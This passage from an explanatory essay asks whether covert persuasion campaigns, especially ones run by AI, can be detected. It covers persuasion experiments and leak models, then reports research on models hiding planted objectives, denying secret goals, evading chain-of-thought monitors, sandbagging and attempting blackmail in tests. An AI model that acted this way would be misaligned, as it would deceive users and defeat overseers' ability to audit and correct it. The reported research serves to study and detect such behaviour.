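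They estimated from this sample that about 32 million Americans had at least one Russian post in their feeds. Most of these people didn't follow a Russian account, and the posts usually reached them because an ordinary account they followed had shared them. By election day, such shares accounted for 75–80% of the exposure. A reader would often have seen a familiar name above the message, as the EPA's Thunderclap readers did.

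Ten percent of participants accounted for 98% of the exposure to Russian posts, and in the last month the typical participant saw none.

The researchers compared each person's answers at the start and end of the campaign. The surveys asked people to place themselves on eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border, and on a scale from liberal to conservative. People also placed Trump and Clinton on the same scales, which showed how far apart they thought the candidates were. On average, exposure was associated with a difference of about 0.05 standard deviations in people's own positions and 0.06 in the perceived distance between the candidates. A few individual results were statistically significant, about as many as would be expected by chance, and none was in the direction the Russians would have wanted.

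For votes, exposure was associated with an estimated fall of 0.18 percentage points in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Trump won each of the three states that decided the election by less than 0.8 points, so a rise at the top of that range could have mattered.

Finding no effect doesn't prove there wasn't one, so Eady and colleagues also tested how large an effect their data could rule out. For 17 of the 18 measures of attitudes and polarisation, they ruled out effects above 0.2 standard deviations. That is good evidence against the idea that the posts transformed people's politics. But 0.2 is ten times the size of Facebook's effect, so they could easily have missed a shift as small as Facebook's.

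The formula suggests why. If you split 1,496 people evenly, the smallest effect you can reliably detect is about 0.15. Following the same people over time lowers that threshold somewhat, but having nearly all the exposure in a tenth of the sample raises it. Exposure also wasn't random, and the researchers say they can't be confident that the relationships they estimated are causal.

They also raise the possibility that the campaign had its largest effect by convincing Americans it had worked. Doubts about whether Trump's victory was legitimate spread after the campaign came to light. If so, the biggest change in people's minds came after the exposure and partly because of it, so that change couldn't have exposed the campaign.

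### AI writing assistants

Facebook's experiment and the Russian campaign had small effects, or none that anyone could find. The latest experiments on opinionated writing assistants suggest that targets can fail to notice larger effects too.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most of them at Cornell University, published two such experiments in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes how they worked. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on whether schools should use standardised tests. Some wrote without help. Others, as they typed, saw suggestions of about 24 words from a model that the researchers had set up to favour the tests, and they could accept these by pressing the tab key. A third group read a list of the model's arguments and then wrote unaided.

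People who wrote with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so the information in the suggestions can't be the whole explanation. About 30% of the people who wrote with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and their views shifted too.

The first experiment hadn't recorded what people thought beforehand, so in the second the researchers asked 1,097 people for their views weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who used the slanted assistant moved from their earlier views towards its side, while the control group's views stayed the same.

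Few people seem to have noticed the assistant's slant. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three-quarters of those who used the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The remaining quarter or so may include people who had no opinion as well as those who noticed the slant. Most users also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking.

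In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, again with a slanted assistant or none. The assistants shifted opinions by *d* = 0.22 in one direction and 0.19 in the other. Only 10% of writers noticed that the model's suggestions were unbalanced when its slant matched their own view, compared with 30% when it went against their view.

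At the end of that experiment, the researchers also asked people what they had thought about social media before the task. The assistant had affected these answers too, by about 0.14 standard deviations. If people's memories of their old opinions move along with their new ones, asking them whether they've changed their minds will miss some of the change. The later experiment avoided this by recording people's views in advance, but targets of real campaigns usually have no such record.

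These results come from a single sitting with a deliberately slanted model, and nobody knows whether the shifts last for weeks or grow with repeated use. The assistants in ordinary email programs are presumably less one-sided, but many more people use them. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) puts the number of people who draft or refine text with AI in the hundreds of millions.

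Mor Naaman, who led the research, told Science News that you would need to sway only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania to flip an election. Pennsylvania casts about seven million votes in a presidential election, so that is a shift of 0.3 percentage points. By the formula above, detecting it would take more than 400,000 people in each of two groups, far more than any poll includes.

### When people do notice

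Still, some people in each of these experiments noticed something, and one person might be enough to raise the alarm. If 22.3% of shoppers notice that a model is pushing certain books, there is a 92% chance that at least one shopper in a group of ten will notice. A company with a million customers would hear complaints on the first day.

Those complaints are hard to tell from the usual ones. The figures from Salvi and colleagues imply that about 12% of the people who used ordinary search also reported a bias. When asked which books the page had favoured, they did little better than chance, so many of them were probably guessing. When the researchers had another version of the model hide its intentions, 14.6% of its users reported a bias, barely more than with ordinary search. These people were also asked directly about bias, which people outside a study usually aren't.

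The model had less influence when it hid its persuasion. The discreet version got 40.7% of people to choose a sponsored book, losing about half of the effect above chance. This supports part of the reply, since the most forceful persuasion is also the easiest to spot. But a persuader can accept a smaller effect to stay hidden.

ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 stood out because it was sudden. The 2023 writing experiment found that people are better at noticing influence that goes against what they already think. Slow influence in a direction the target already favours lacks both of these giveaways.

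Noticing a persuasion attempt can help people resist it, though only partly. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), an AI model tried to talk people out of misconceptions. People who had first been told that the model was biased against their party changed their minds 23–28% less than others did. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a more general warning before a conversation also helped.

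Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned some people in advance that the writing assistant was biased and told others afterwards, but "nothing helped," as Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. One possible reason is that people can argue back against a chatbot, whereas a writing assistant's suggestions appear as the next words of their own essay. In any case, a warning can't be what first exposes a campaign, because whoever gives it must already know about the campaign.

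Outsiders are most likely to detect effects on the body. Doctors and families can see them without asking the patient what he believes, and some are so rare without the cause that a rise is obvious. Heavy smokers' risk of lung cancer was so much higher than non-smokers' that researchers could detect the difference by studying a few hundred patients. Relatives and psychiatrists likewise noticed when people who talked to ChatGPT for months lost touch with reality, although they couldn't be sure how much the chatbot had contributed.

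An illness is evidence about its cause. Epidemiologists could learn from lung cancer cases that cigarettes were dangerous, but not that the industry's lawyers were choosing scientists.

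## What exposed campaigns can and cannot show about hidden ones

All seven cases in the table are campaigns that somebody exposed. Campaigns that are still secret can't be included, which creates a distortion called a selection effect.

Suppose companies and governments have run 100 covert campaigns, and 40 of them had an insider who was inclined to talk. Insiders expose 30 of those 40, and outsiders expose three of the other 60. A historian would know of 33 campaigns and could correctly say that insiders exposed most of them. Fewer than half of all the campaigns had an insider inclined to talk, but the historian might conclude that most did. The historian also couldn't tell from the 33 known cases whether 67 campaigns were still hidden or 67,000.

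Nobody can work out what share of secrets comes out, because nobody can give an example of a secret that is still being kept, however many there are. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, takes this argument from the philosopher David Coady. Coady adds that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, so one that comes to light late may still have succeeded.

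The known cases can support the claim that exposure depends on insiders and records, because that claim is only about campaigns that came to light. But they can't show that insiders and records will eventually expose most campaigns.

### Tobacco companies that kept or destroyed their files

The US settlements that opened other tobacco companies' files did not bind Japan Tobacco, the world's third-largest tobacco company in 2010. According to *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china*, even Japanese courts had no power to subpoena its internal records. Japan Tobacco had faced 24 lawsuits by 2008, compared with 3,329 against British American Tobacco by the end of 2007.

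That paper drew on a search of the UCSF archive for material on Japan Tobacco's business in China. The search found 1,181 documents, of which 39 were usable. Part of the drop came from removing duplicates and documents irrelevant to the paper's narrow question. But the paper also concluded that Japan Tobacco had released fewer documents than its two larger rivals.

Some possible signs of the company's influence were visible without its files. Japan's finance ministry, which owned most of the company, had no representatives at the first two negotiating sessions for the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty. By the sixth session it had as many as the health ministry, and the Japanese delegation successfully pushed for more optional language. But outsiders couldn't tell from this record what, if anything, the company had asked the delegates to do. Critics of the American companies were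 in a similar position before 1994.

So we can't conclude from the archives that British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports but Japan Tobacco didn't. Japan Tobacco may have behaved better, or it may have done the same and kept the evidence private.

The opened files have gaps too. In *Tobacco industry issues management organizations*, McDaniel, Intinarelli and Malone (2008) used about 1,000 documents to reconstruct the history of INFOTAB, the industry's information centre. They say their account probably understates what the organisation did, because tobacco companies had a history of destroying documents.

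One episode in the surviving files shows what such destruction could hide. INFOTAB's predecessor hired a British firm, METRA, to study whether advertising affected tobacco consumption. METRA found no significant relationship, which suited the industry, but it also found that higher prices reduced smoking and refused to drop that result. The industry body then decided not to give the price finding to the European Commission because it might have led governments to raise prices, and the Commission's officials, who had never heard of the finding, couldn't have noticed that it was missing.

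### What an auditor's collapse revealed about hidden fraud

Researchers who study corporate fraud have the same problem. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all reported frauds in large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that detection relied more on employees, the media and industry regulators than on investors, auditors or the SEC. The sample did not include frauds that nobody had reported.

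To estimate how many others there were, the same researchers studied companies that had suddenly come under much closer scrutiny, the former clients of Arthur Andersen (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023, *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*). Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001, when an accounting scandal brought down its client Enron. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards, and its other clients had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to check the old books carefully. Journalists and short sellers, investors who profit when a share price falls, were also looking for the next Enron.

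The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted frauds that had begun before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The frauds predated the extra scrutiny, so it couldn't have deterred them. If fraud had been equally common in the two groups, and the scrutiny exposed all of it among the former Andersen clients, then:

share normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies / rate at former Andersen clients

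For example, if investigators exposed fraud at 2% of the other companies and 6% of the former Andersen clients, ordinary scrutiny would be catching a third of frauds. The best estimate of that share was 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.45), so about two-thirds of frauds would normally stay hidden.

The evidence does not suggest that Andersen's clients were more dishonest. They were not significantly more likely to show signs of fraud on any of eight measures for 1998–2000. In 2004–2006, when the special attention had faded, the two groups' rates of exposure no longer differed significantly.

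It's less plausible that the scrutiny exposed every fraud. If it exposed only 80%, the share normally detected would be 0.33 × 0.8, or about 26%. This is why Dyck and colleagues treat their figure of 33% as an upper limit.

The estimate also depends on what counts as fraud. It ranged from 0.29 for frauds that auditors detected, a sample of only 21, to 0.52 for cases that led to SEC enforcement action. The researchers stress that these are alleged frauds, because companies settled the lawsuits before a court could rule on intent.

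### Why the estimate doesn't carry over to persuasion

Outsiders probably detect a smaller share of covert persuasion campaigns than of corporate frauds, so it would be wrong to say that a third of campaigns come to light. This is a guess based on two differences. First, listed companies have to publish accounts, auditors check the records behind them, and the law defines a misstatement, but no company has to publish a list of the articles it has ghost-written. Second, a fraud can come out when the money runs out, while a persuasion campaign can end without drawing attention.

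A similar estimate for persuasion would need two comparable groups, only one of which came under sudden scrutiny. The tobacco settlements come closest, but they covered only a handful of companies that people already suspected. Japan Tobacco, a largely state-owned company with a different home market, is a poor comparison. A better test would be a public relations firm whose complete files became public at once. Researchers could then check how many of its hidden campaigns anyone had already discovered.

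The fraud study does show how misleading a list of known cases can be. The former Andersen clients had seemed no worse than other companies, but people who looked harder at them found about three times as much fraud.

### A formula for leaks

David Robert Grimes, a researcher at the University of Oxford, tried to use the number of people who know a secret to calculate how long it should last. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. His model counts only exposure by insiders, whether deliberate or accidental (Grimes, 2016, *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*).

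Let *N* be the number of people who know, and *p* the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a given year. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, sets out the steps. The chance that two people both keep the secret for a year is (1 − *p*)², for three people it is (1 − *p*)³, and for *N* people it is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one leak in a year is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Grimes uses this as the yearly rate of leaks, so the chance of exposure by year *t* is:

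*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*))

Here exp means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

Grimes also tried to allow for conspirators dying off, but made a mistake in doing so. Three days after publication, a reader posting as nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, pointed out that some of Grimes's curves fell over time. This is impossible, because the curves showed the chance that a secret had already come out. That March, Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the faulty step with an integral that adds up the changing risk over time. The formula above assumes that *N* stays constant, so the correction doesn't affect it.

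Grimes's main estimate of *p* is 4.09 in a million. Rounding it to 4 in a million gives these chances of exposure within 25 years:

| People who know (*N*) | Chance of a leak that exposes the secret |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | about 10% |
| 10,000 | 62% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% |

With 1,000 people, for instance, the chance of a leak is about 0.4% in any one year and just under 10% over 25 years (1 − exp(−0.1)).

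The formula caps the rate of leaks at one per year, which hardly matters for small groups but gives odd results for very large ones. The chance of exposure takes at least three years to reach 95%, however many people know. This is largely why Grimes's figures for imaginary plots of 400,000 people or more all fall between 3.15 and 3.7 years.

### Where the leak rate comes from

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out. Edward Snowden exposed PRISM, a surveillance programme at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Peter Buxtun exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Frederic Whitehurst exposed unsound forensic work at the FBI. For each case, Grimes assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, and calculated *p* from that assumption.

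| Case | People counted | Years until exposure | *p*, per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 |
| Tuskegee | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 |
| FBI forensics | 500 | 6 | 245 |

The headcounts are rough. The PRISM figure is the NSA's entire staff. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) objects that perhaps only hundreds or even tens of people knew. If 300 people knew, *p* would be about 409 in a million, a hundred times higher than with the full staff. Grimes deliberately chose large headcounts because they give a low *p*, which favours the conspirators.

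In the discussion that nmrqip started, Robbins argued that nobody could derive a general leak rate from three cases when one value was over 50 times the others. The paper's editor replied that three estimates were better than none.

All three cases were also exposed secrets, so the selection effect applies to *p* itself. Grimes acknowledges that this might make *p* too high but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere outweigh it.

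The bias could be large. If 100 campaigns were each known to 1,000 people and the true *p* were 4 in a million, about ten would come out within 25 years. For one that came out after 12 years, Grimes's method would assume that the chance of exposure by then was at least 50%, which gives a *p* of about 60 in a million, 15 times the true value. The actual chance was less than 5%. Including the 90 or so campaigns that stayed secret would correct the error, but nobody knows about them. Overstating how many people knew about a campaign lowers the estimate, and we can't tell from exposed cases which error is larger.

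### Why one leak may not be enough

The formula assumes that each person leaks independently and with the same probability. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses a term from the philosopher Charles Pigden, who calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members would lose little and gain a lot by exposing it. What members stand to lose or gain varies between organisations and tends to be similar among colleagues.

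Suppose half of all organisations have a *p* of 8 in a million, and nobody in the other half ever talks. The average is still 4 in a million. For a secret known to 100,000 people for 25 years, putting that average into the formula gives a chance of exposure above 99.9%. The true figure is about 50%, because the first kind of organisation almost always leaks and the second never does. A study of only exposed cases would include only the first kind.

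One leak can also make further exposure more likely. In the tobacco case, analyses of the Williams papers seem to have helped later plaintiffs get more documents. By contrast, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper by Grimes, calls his model "memoryless", meaning that the risk of exposure next year doesn't depend on how long the secret has lasted.

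In the model, a single leak also ends the secret, but two of Grimes's own examples suggest otherwise. Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Others raised ethical questions about the Tuskegee study in the mid-1960s, years before Buxtun's disclosure in 1972. Hagen argues that conspirators may not need complete secrecy if they can plausibly deny what comes out. Similarly, Cambridge Analytica stayed in business for more than two years after the *Guardian*'s 2015 report.

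So *p* has to mean the chance of a leak that people believe and act on. This partly answers Robbins, who finds Grimes's figure absurdly low given how much people gossip. People may talk fairly often without outsiders taking much notice.

### When nobody knows

Ross points out that arguments about loose talk can't rule out small conspiracies that never need to recruit anyone. In the table, ten people have only a 0.1% chance of leaking over 25 years. Taken literally, this means that an AI persuader with no human accomplices would be only slightly safer from leaks than ten discreet people.

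But none of Grimes's three cases involved a group that small. He notes that some fairly small conspiracies, such as Watergate, came out quickly. If *p* were 4 in a million, a leak from Watergate would have been extremely unlikely, so either *p* is much higher for some small groups or something other than a leak exposed them, as when police caught the Watergate burglars in the act.

AI would make a bigger difference to campaigns that once needed thousands of people. Suppose a campaign wants to hold a separate conversation with each of a million voters. If that takes 10,000 staff who know its purpose, the formula gives a 62% chance of a leak within 25 years. If AI systems hold the conversations and only ten people know, the chance falls to 0.1%.

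With *N* = 0, the formula gives exactly zero, because (1 − *p*)^0 is 1. But this closes only the insider route. Grimes left discovery by outsiders out of his model and says it would make exposure more likely. If outsiders have a chance *E* of finding the campaign some other way, and the two routes are independent, the total chance of exposure is:

1 − (1 − *L*)(1 − *E*)

When *L* is zero, this equals *E*. For instance, the AI agent with the false identities had no human accomplice, but AISI's security alarm still led to its discovery. Nobody has a good estimate of *E* for AI persuaders in general.

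## What could replace a defector when the persuader is an AI

If an AI system secretly influenced people for its own ends, outsiders might never find out. The argument goes like this:

1. Outsiders have mostly learned of covert campaigns from someone who knew about them or from records they could read.
2. An AI acting alone need have no human accomplice.
3. Changes in people's minds seldom reveal a campaign.
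4. So an AI's influence could go unfound.

The argument is weakest in the step from the second premise to the conclusion, because an AI without accomplices may still leave logs on the computers it runs on. But the logs help only if somebody reads and understands them.

### People with an AI, and an AI on its own

People have run most covert AI persuasion so far, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit. Even if AI reduces how many people need to know about a campaign, those who do know can still defect, and a court can still order them to hand over their emails.

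The company that builds a model could also use it this way, for example by choosing which political positions it argues for. That might take only a few employees, but their colleagues could find out, and the instructions or training data would be evidence of what they had done.

An AI pursuing its own ends would have no potential defector around it. AISI's records show that an agent invented several people to pressure a stranger, although nobody had told it to. Researchers have also trained models to hide an objective. But there is no good evidence that any current system has kept up its own persuasion campaign across many separate conversations, or could keep one out of its records, so both remain guesses about far more capable systems.

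ChatGPT's flattery in 2025 fits neither description, since there's no sign of a plan by people or by the model.

### How persuasive current systems are

AI's ability to persuade is much better established. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged typed messages with a partner for about 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. The researchers randomly assigned either a person or an AI model to argue for the proposal. A control group chatted with an AI model about something non-political. Nobody told participants which kind of partner they had.

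| Persuader | Change in agreement, compared with the control group |
| --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI models (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 points |

The human debaters included four world champions, chose the topics themselves and could win up to £1,000. Even so, none of the 275 individuals in the first two experiments did better than the AI average.

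The models' advantage seems to come from how much they can write. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People were barely more likely to feel lied to when more of their partner's claims were false (the correlation was 0.05), so inaccuracy that might have alerted them mostly went unnoticed.

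In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to a canvasser who had worked for a firm that fundraised for the charity gave about 7 pence more.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. There was also no detectable effect on a new donation. A single conversation evidently has little lasting effect, but many people talk to chatbots every week, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

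The influence is also harder to detect later because it fades. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, then by the usual sample-size formula you would need about 60 people in each group to detect the effect right after the conversation, and about 2,700 to detect what remained months later. You would also need to know who had talked to the AI.

The participants were paid volunteers who discussed a set subject with a model instructed to persuade them. The experiments show what current models can do when told to persuade, but not that they do it unprompted.

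### Staff at the developers

If an AI has no accomplices, the closest thing to an insider is an employee of the company that built it. Employees might know nothing about the AI's aims, but they could know that it had failed a test or set off an alarm and that the company hadn't disclosed it. Similarly, more than 30 people at Facebook knew that Kogan had broken the company's rules when the public did not.

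Speaking out can be expensive. In 2024, OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in equity because he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal.

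The same article describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objection and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. It is very hard for outsiders to tell who is right in such a dispute, and other employees will know that when they decide whether to speak out.

Some laws now protect employees who report dangers even if no law has been broken. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models to retaliate against employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But it covers only staff who work on critical safety risks, and a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over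 $1 billion in damage. New York's general labour law protects workers in any industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

Since August 2026, European Union law has protected whistleblowers who report breaches of the AI Act. The Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm.

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a US federal bill, would protect contractors as well as current and former employees, according to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. They would need only to have acted in good faith and would not have to prove that anyone broke the law. Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal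 AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects both parties to be interested in AI safety but thinks divided government makes any law uncertain.

An employee who found that a chatbot was slowly moving its users' opinions on, say, immigration might not clearly qualify under any of these laws, because nobody would be obviously hurt and the company might have broken no rule. Whistleblower law also can't help when employees have nothing to report, as with ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, which OpenAI's testers hadn't identified.

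### Auditing a model with a planted objective

In 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested whether auditors could find a hidden objective that researchers had planted in a model. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Samuel Marks and colleagues, describes the test. In training, programs called reward models score an AI's replies. The researchers taught their model that these programs had particular biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The model learned to satisfy the biases and to conceal this from users.

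Four teams that didn't know the objective then investigated the model. Three teams could examine the model's internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and failed to find the objective.

The training data served much the same purpose as the tobacco companies' files. But these teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers had planted it using documents that described it. If a model picked up an objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

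*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which reads a model's internal computations more directly. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the model's vocabulary, the method finds the pattern of internal activity that, on average over a thousand texts, makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later. Comparing the model's activity at any moment with these patterns gives a ranked list of tokens that the model is disposed to say, including ones it never writes.

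They applied the lens to the model from Anthropic's audit as it began its replies. The words "reward" and "bias" kept appearing among the top 25, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model without the planted objective, and an older method, the logit lens, missed both words in the audited model. In a different model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, the lens found words such as "secretly" and "trick" on ordinary coding requests.

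This is some of the best evidence that a model's computations can serve as an internal document. But Gurnee and colleagues already knew the objective, so they knew which words to count. An investigator who didn't would have to read many lists of 25 words and notice that "reward" was out of place, like a historian searching an archive without knowing the project's name. The lens can also show only concepts that fit in one word or part of a word, and some of its lists make no sense.

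The researchers also warn that a well-practised behaviour could bypass the part of the computation that the lens reads. That may be a serious gap for behaviours like flattery, since a model might agree with people out of habit without representing anything like "deceive".

Tests can also give a misleadingly clean record. In a staged scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a chance to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" early on, and the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed the internal patterns for such words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. It still refused on ethical grounds in most runs, but recognising the test explained part of its good behaviour. Records of a model's ordinary use could therefore reveal things that its test results don't.

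### The chain of thought

The easiest record to read is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Like an internal memo, it may contain reasons that the model omits from its reply.

That record has become less informative in at least one leading model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on September 3, reported that Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote there and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to underperform deliberately on an evaluation without being caught, it could do so, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

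Most of this comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to avoid detection. The company found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI still concluded that auditors need methods besides reading the chain of thought.

Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were worried about Astra's design, a looped transformer. Looped transformers pass information through the same internal layers repeatedly, so they can do more work without writing anything down. The experts mainly worried that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo, who now forecasts the effects of AI, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard. The essay *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that within a year the chain of thought will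 probably be unable to do the job it does now. OpenAI's measurements give this prediction some support.

The developer usually holds these records. An auditor inside the company might discover an AI's hidden influence, but the public would not learn of it unless the company announced it, an employee leaked it, or a court or regulator demanded the files. With better records, a company could learn what its AI is doing without a defector, but the public might still need a human defector to find out.

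### Training models to admit misconduct

If an AI has no human accomplice who might confess, perhaps the AI itself could. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to train a model to do this. After the model answers, it is prompted to write a separate "confession" that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubtful points.

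A separate program scores the confession only for honesty, and that score doesn't affect the reward for the main answer, so the model isn't penalised in training for admitting that it cheated. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare the arrangement to an "anonymous tip line", except that the informant is reporting their own offence and keeps the proceeds.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, it misbehaved and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. The description suggests this is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it misbehaved half the time, it would have hidden or missed about 9% of its misbehaviour.

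OpenAI also deliberately used a weak program to score both the main answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit the weakness in its answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

Almost all the missed confessions occurred because the instructions were ambiguous or the model failed to identify what it had done as wrong. That is reassuring about deliberate lying, but it makes confessions less reliable for detecting influence that nobody planned. A model that had learned to flatter people might truthfully report that it had followed every instruction. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says it hasn't trained confessions at large scale.

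*Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) tested something closer to covert persuasion by giving GPT-4.1 an ordinary job and a secret objective. In one task, the model acted as a tutor while trying to get the student's email address. In another, it booked travel but had to choose American Airlines even when other flights were far cheaper. When the researchers asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the model denied it.

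The researchers then trained the model on 770 short exchanges about school-level facts. In each, the model gave a right or wrong answer and then said truthfully whether the answer had been right. The training contained no secret objectives. Yet when the researchers gave the model secret objectives again and questioned it, it nearly always admitted having one, despite instructions not to.

The F1 score for this questioning, which combines the share of hidden objectives it caught with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. The model also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, depending on the task.

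Training the model to admit mistakes about school subjects carried over surprisingly well to admitting a secret objective. But that objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to report text in front of it. An objective acquired in training would leave no such text to report. Training the model to admit mistakes also didn't stop it from pursuing the objective.

This method might work best against people who use an AI to persuade covertly, such as a shop owner who instructs a chatbot to push certain products. A customer could ask the chatbot whether it has such instructions. But a dishonest owner could choose a model without the training.

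### AI systems as informants

An AI might also tell the target without being asked. In the same paper, Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 short role-plays in which its instructions ordered it to deceive. As a medical consultant, for example, it had to promote traditional remedies over evidence-based treatments, and as a legal assistant it had to exaggerate a client's risks to bring in larger fees. A user unaware of the order then asked an innocent question.

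Another AI model scored each reply 1 if it followed the deceptive order, 0 if it refused the order and told the user, and 0.5 if it did neither. The average score began at 0.38.

The researchers then interrupted the model partway through other tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to write reflections based on ethical principles. On the same role-plays, with no request to reflect, the average fell to 0.05, almost entirely because the model more often refused and told the user about the order. In effect, it had become an insider who warns the target directly. But the scenarios were brief and artificial, and the secret belonged to the people giving the orders.

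Developers could use one AI to uncover another's secrets. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models for *AuditBench* from Llama 3.3, a model that anyone can download. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret loyalty to a country, and trained the models not to confess. An investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour.

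When the investigator used only ordinary conversation, at least one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another AI to write many varied openings for the test model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The investigator reliably found behaviours that show up in everyday replies, such as flattery. It found much less when the researchers had taught a model its behaviour through examples and then trained it more strongly not to confess.

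Tools that read the models' internal workings helped with some of the easier models but did worse overall than the best questioning tools. The researchers didn't test the Jacobian lens. Sometimes a tool produced useful evidence, but the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

The success rates probably overstate how useful the investigator would be to developers, because it was told there was a planted behaviour to find. Developers would want to know whether a model has a hidden behaviour at all. An investigator that always makes ten guesses would make ten wrong guesses about a model with no hidden behaviour, and even a successful run can include nine wrong guesses.

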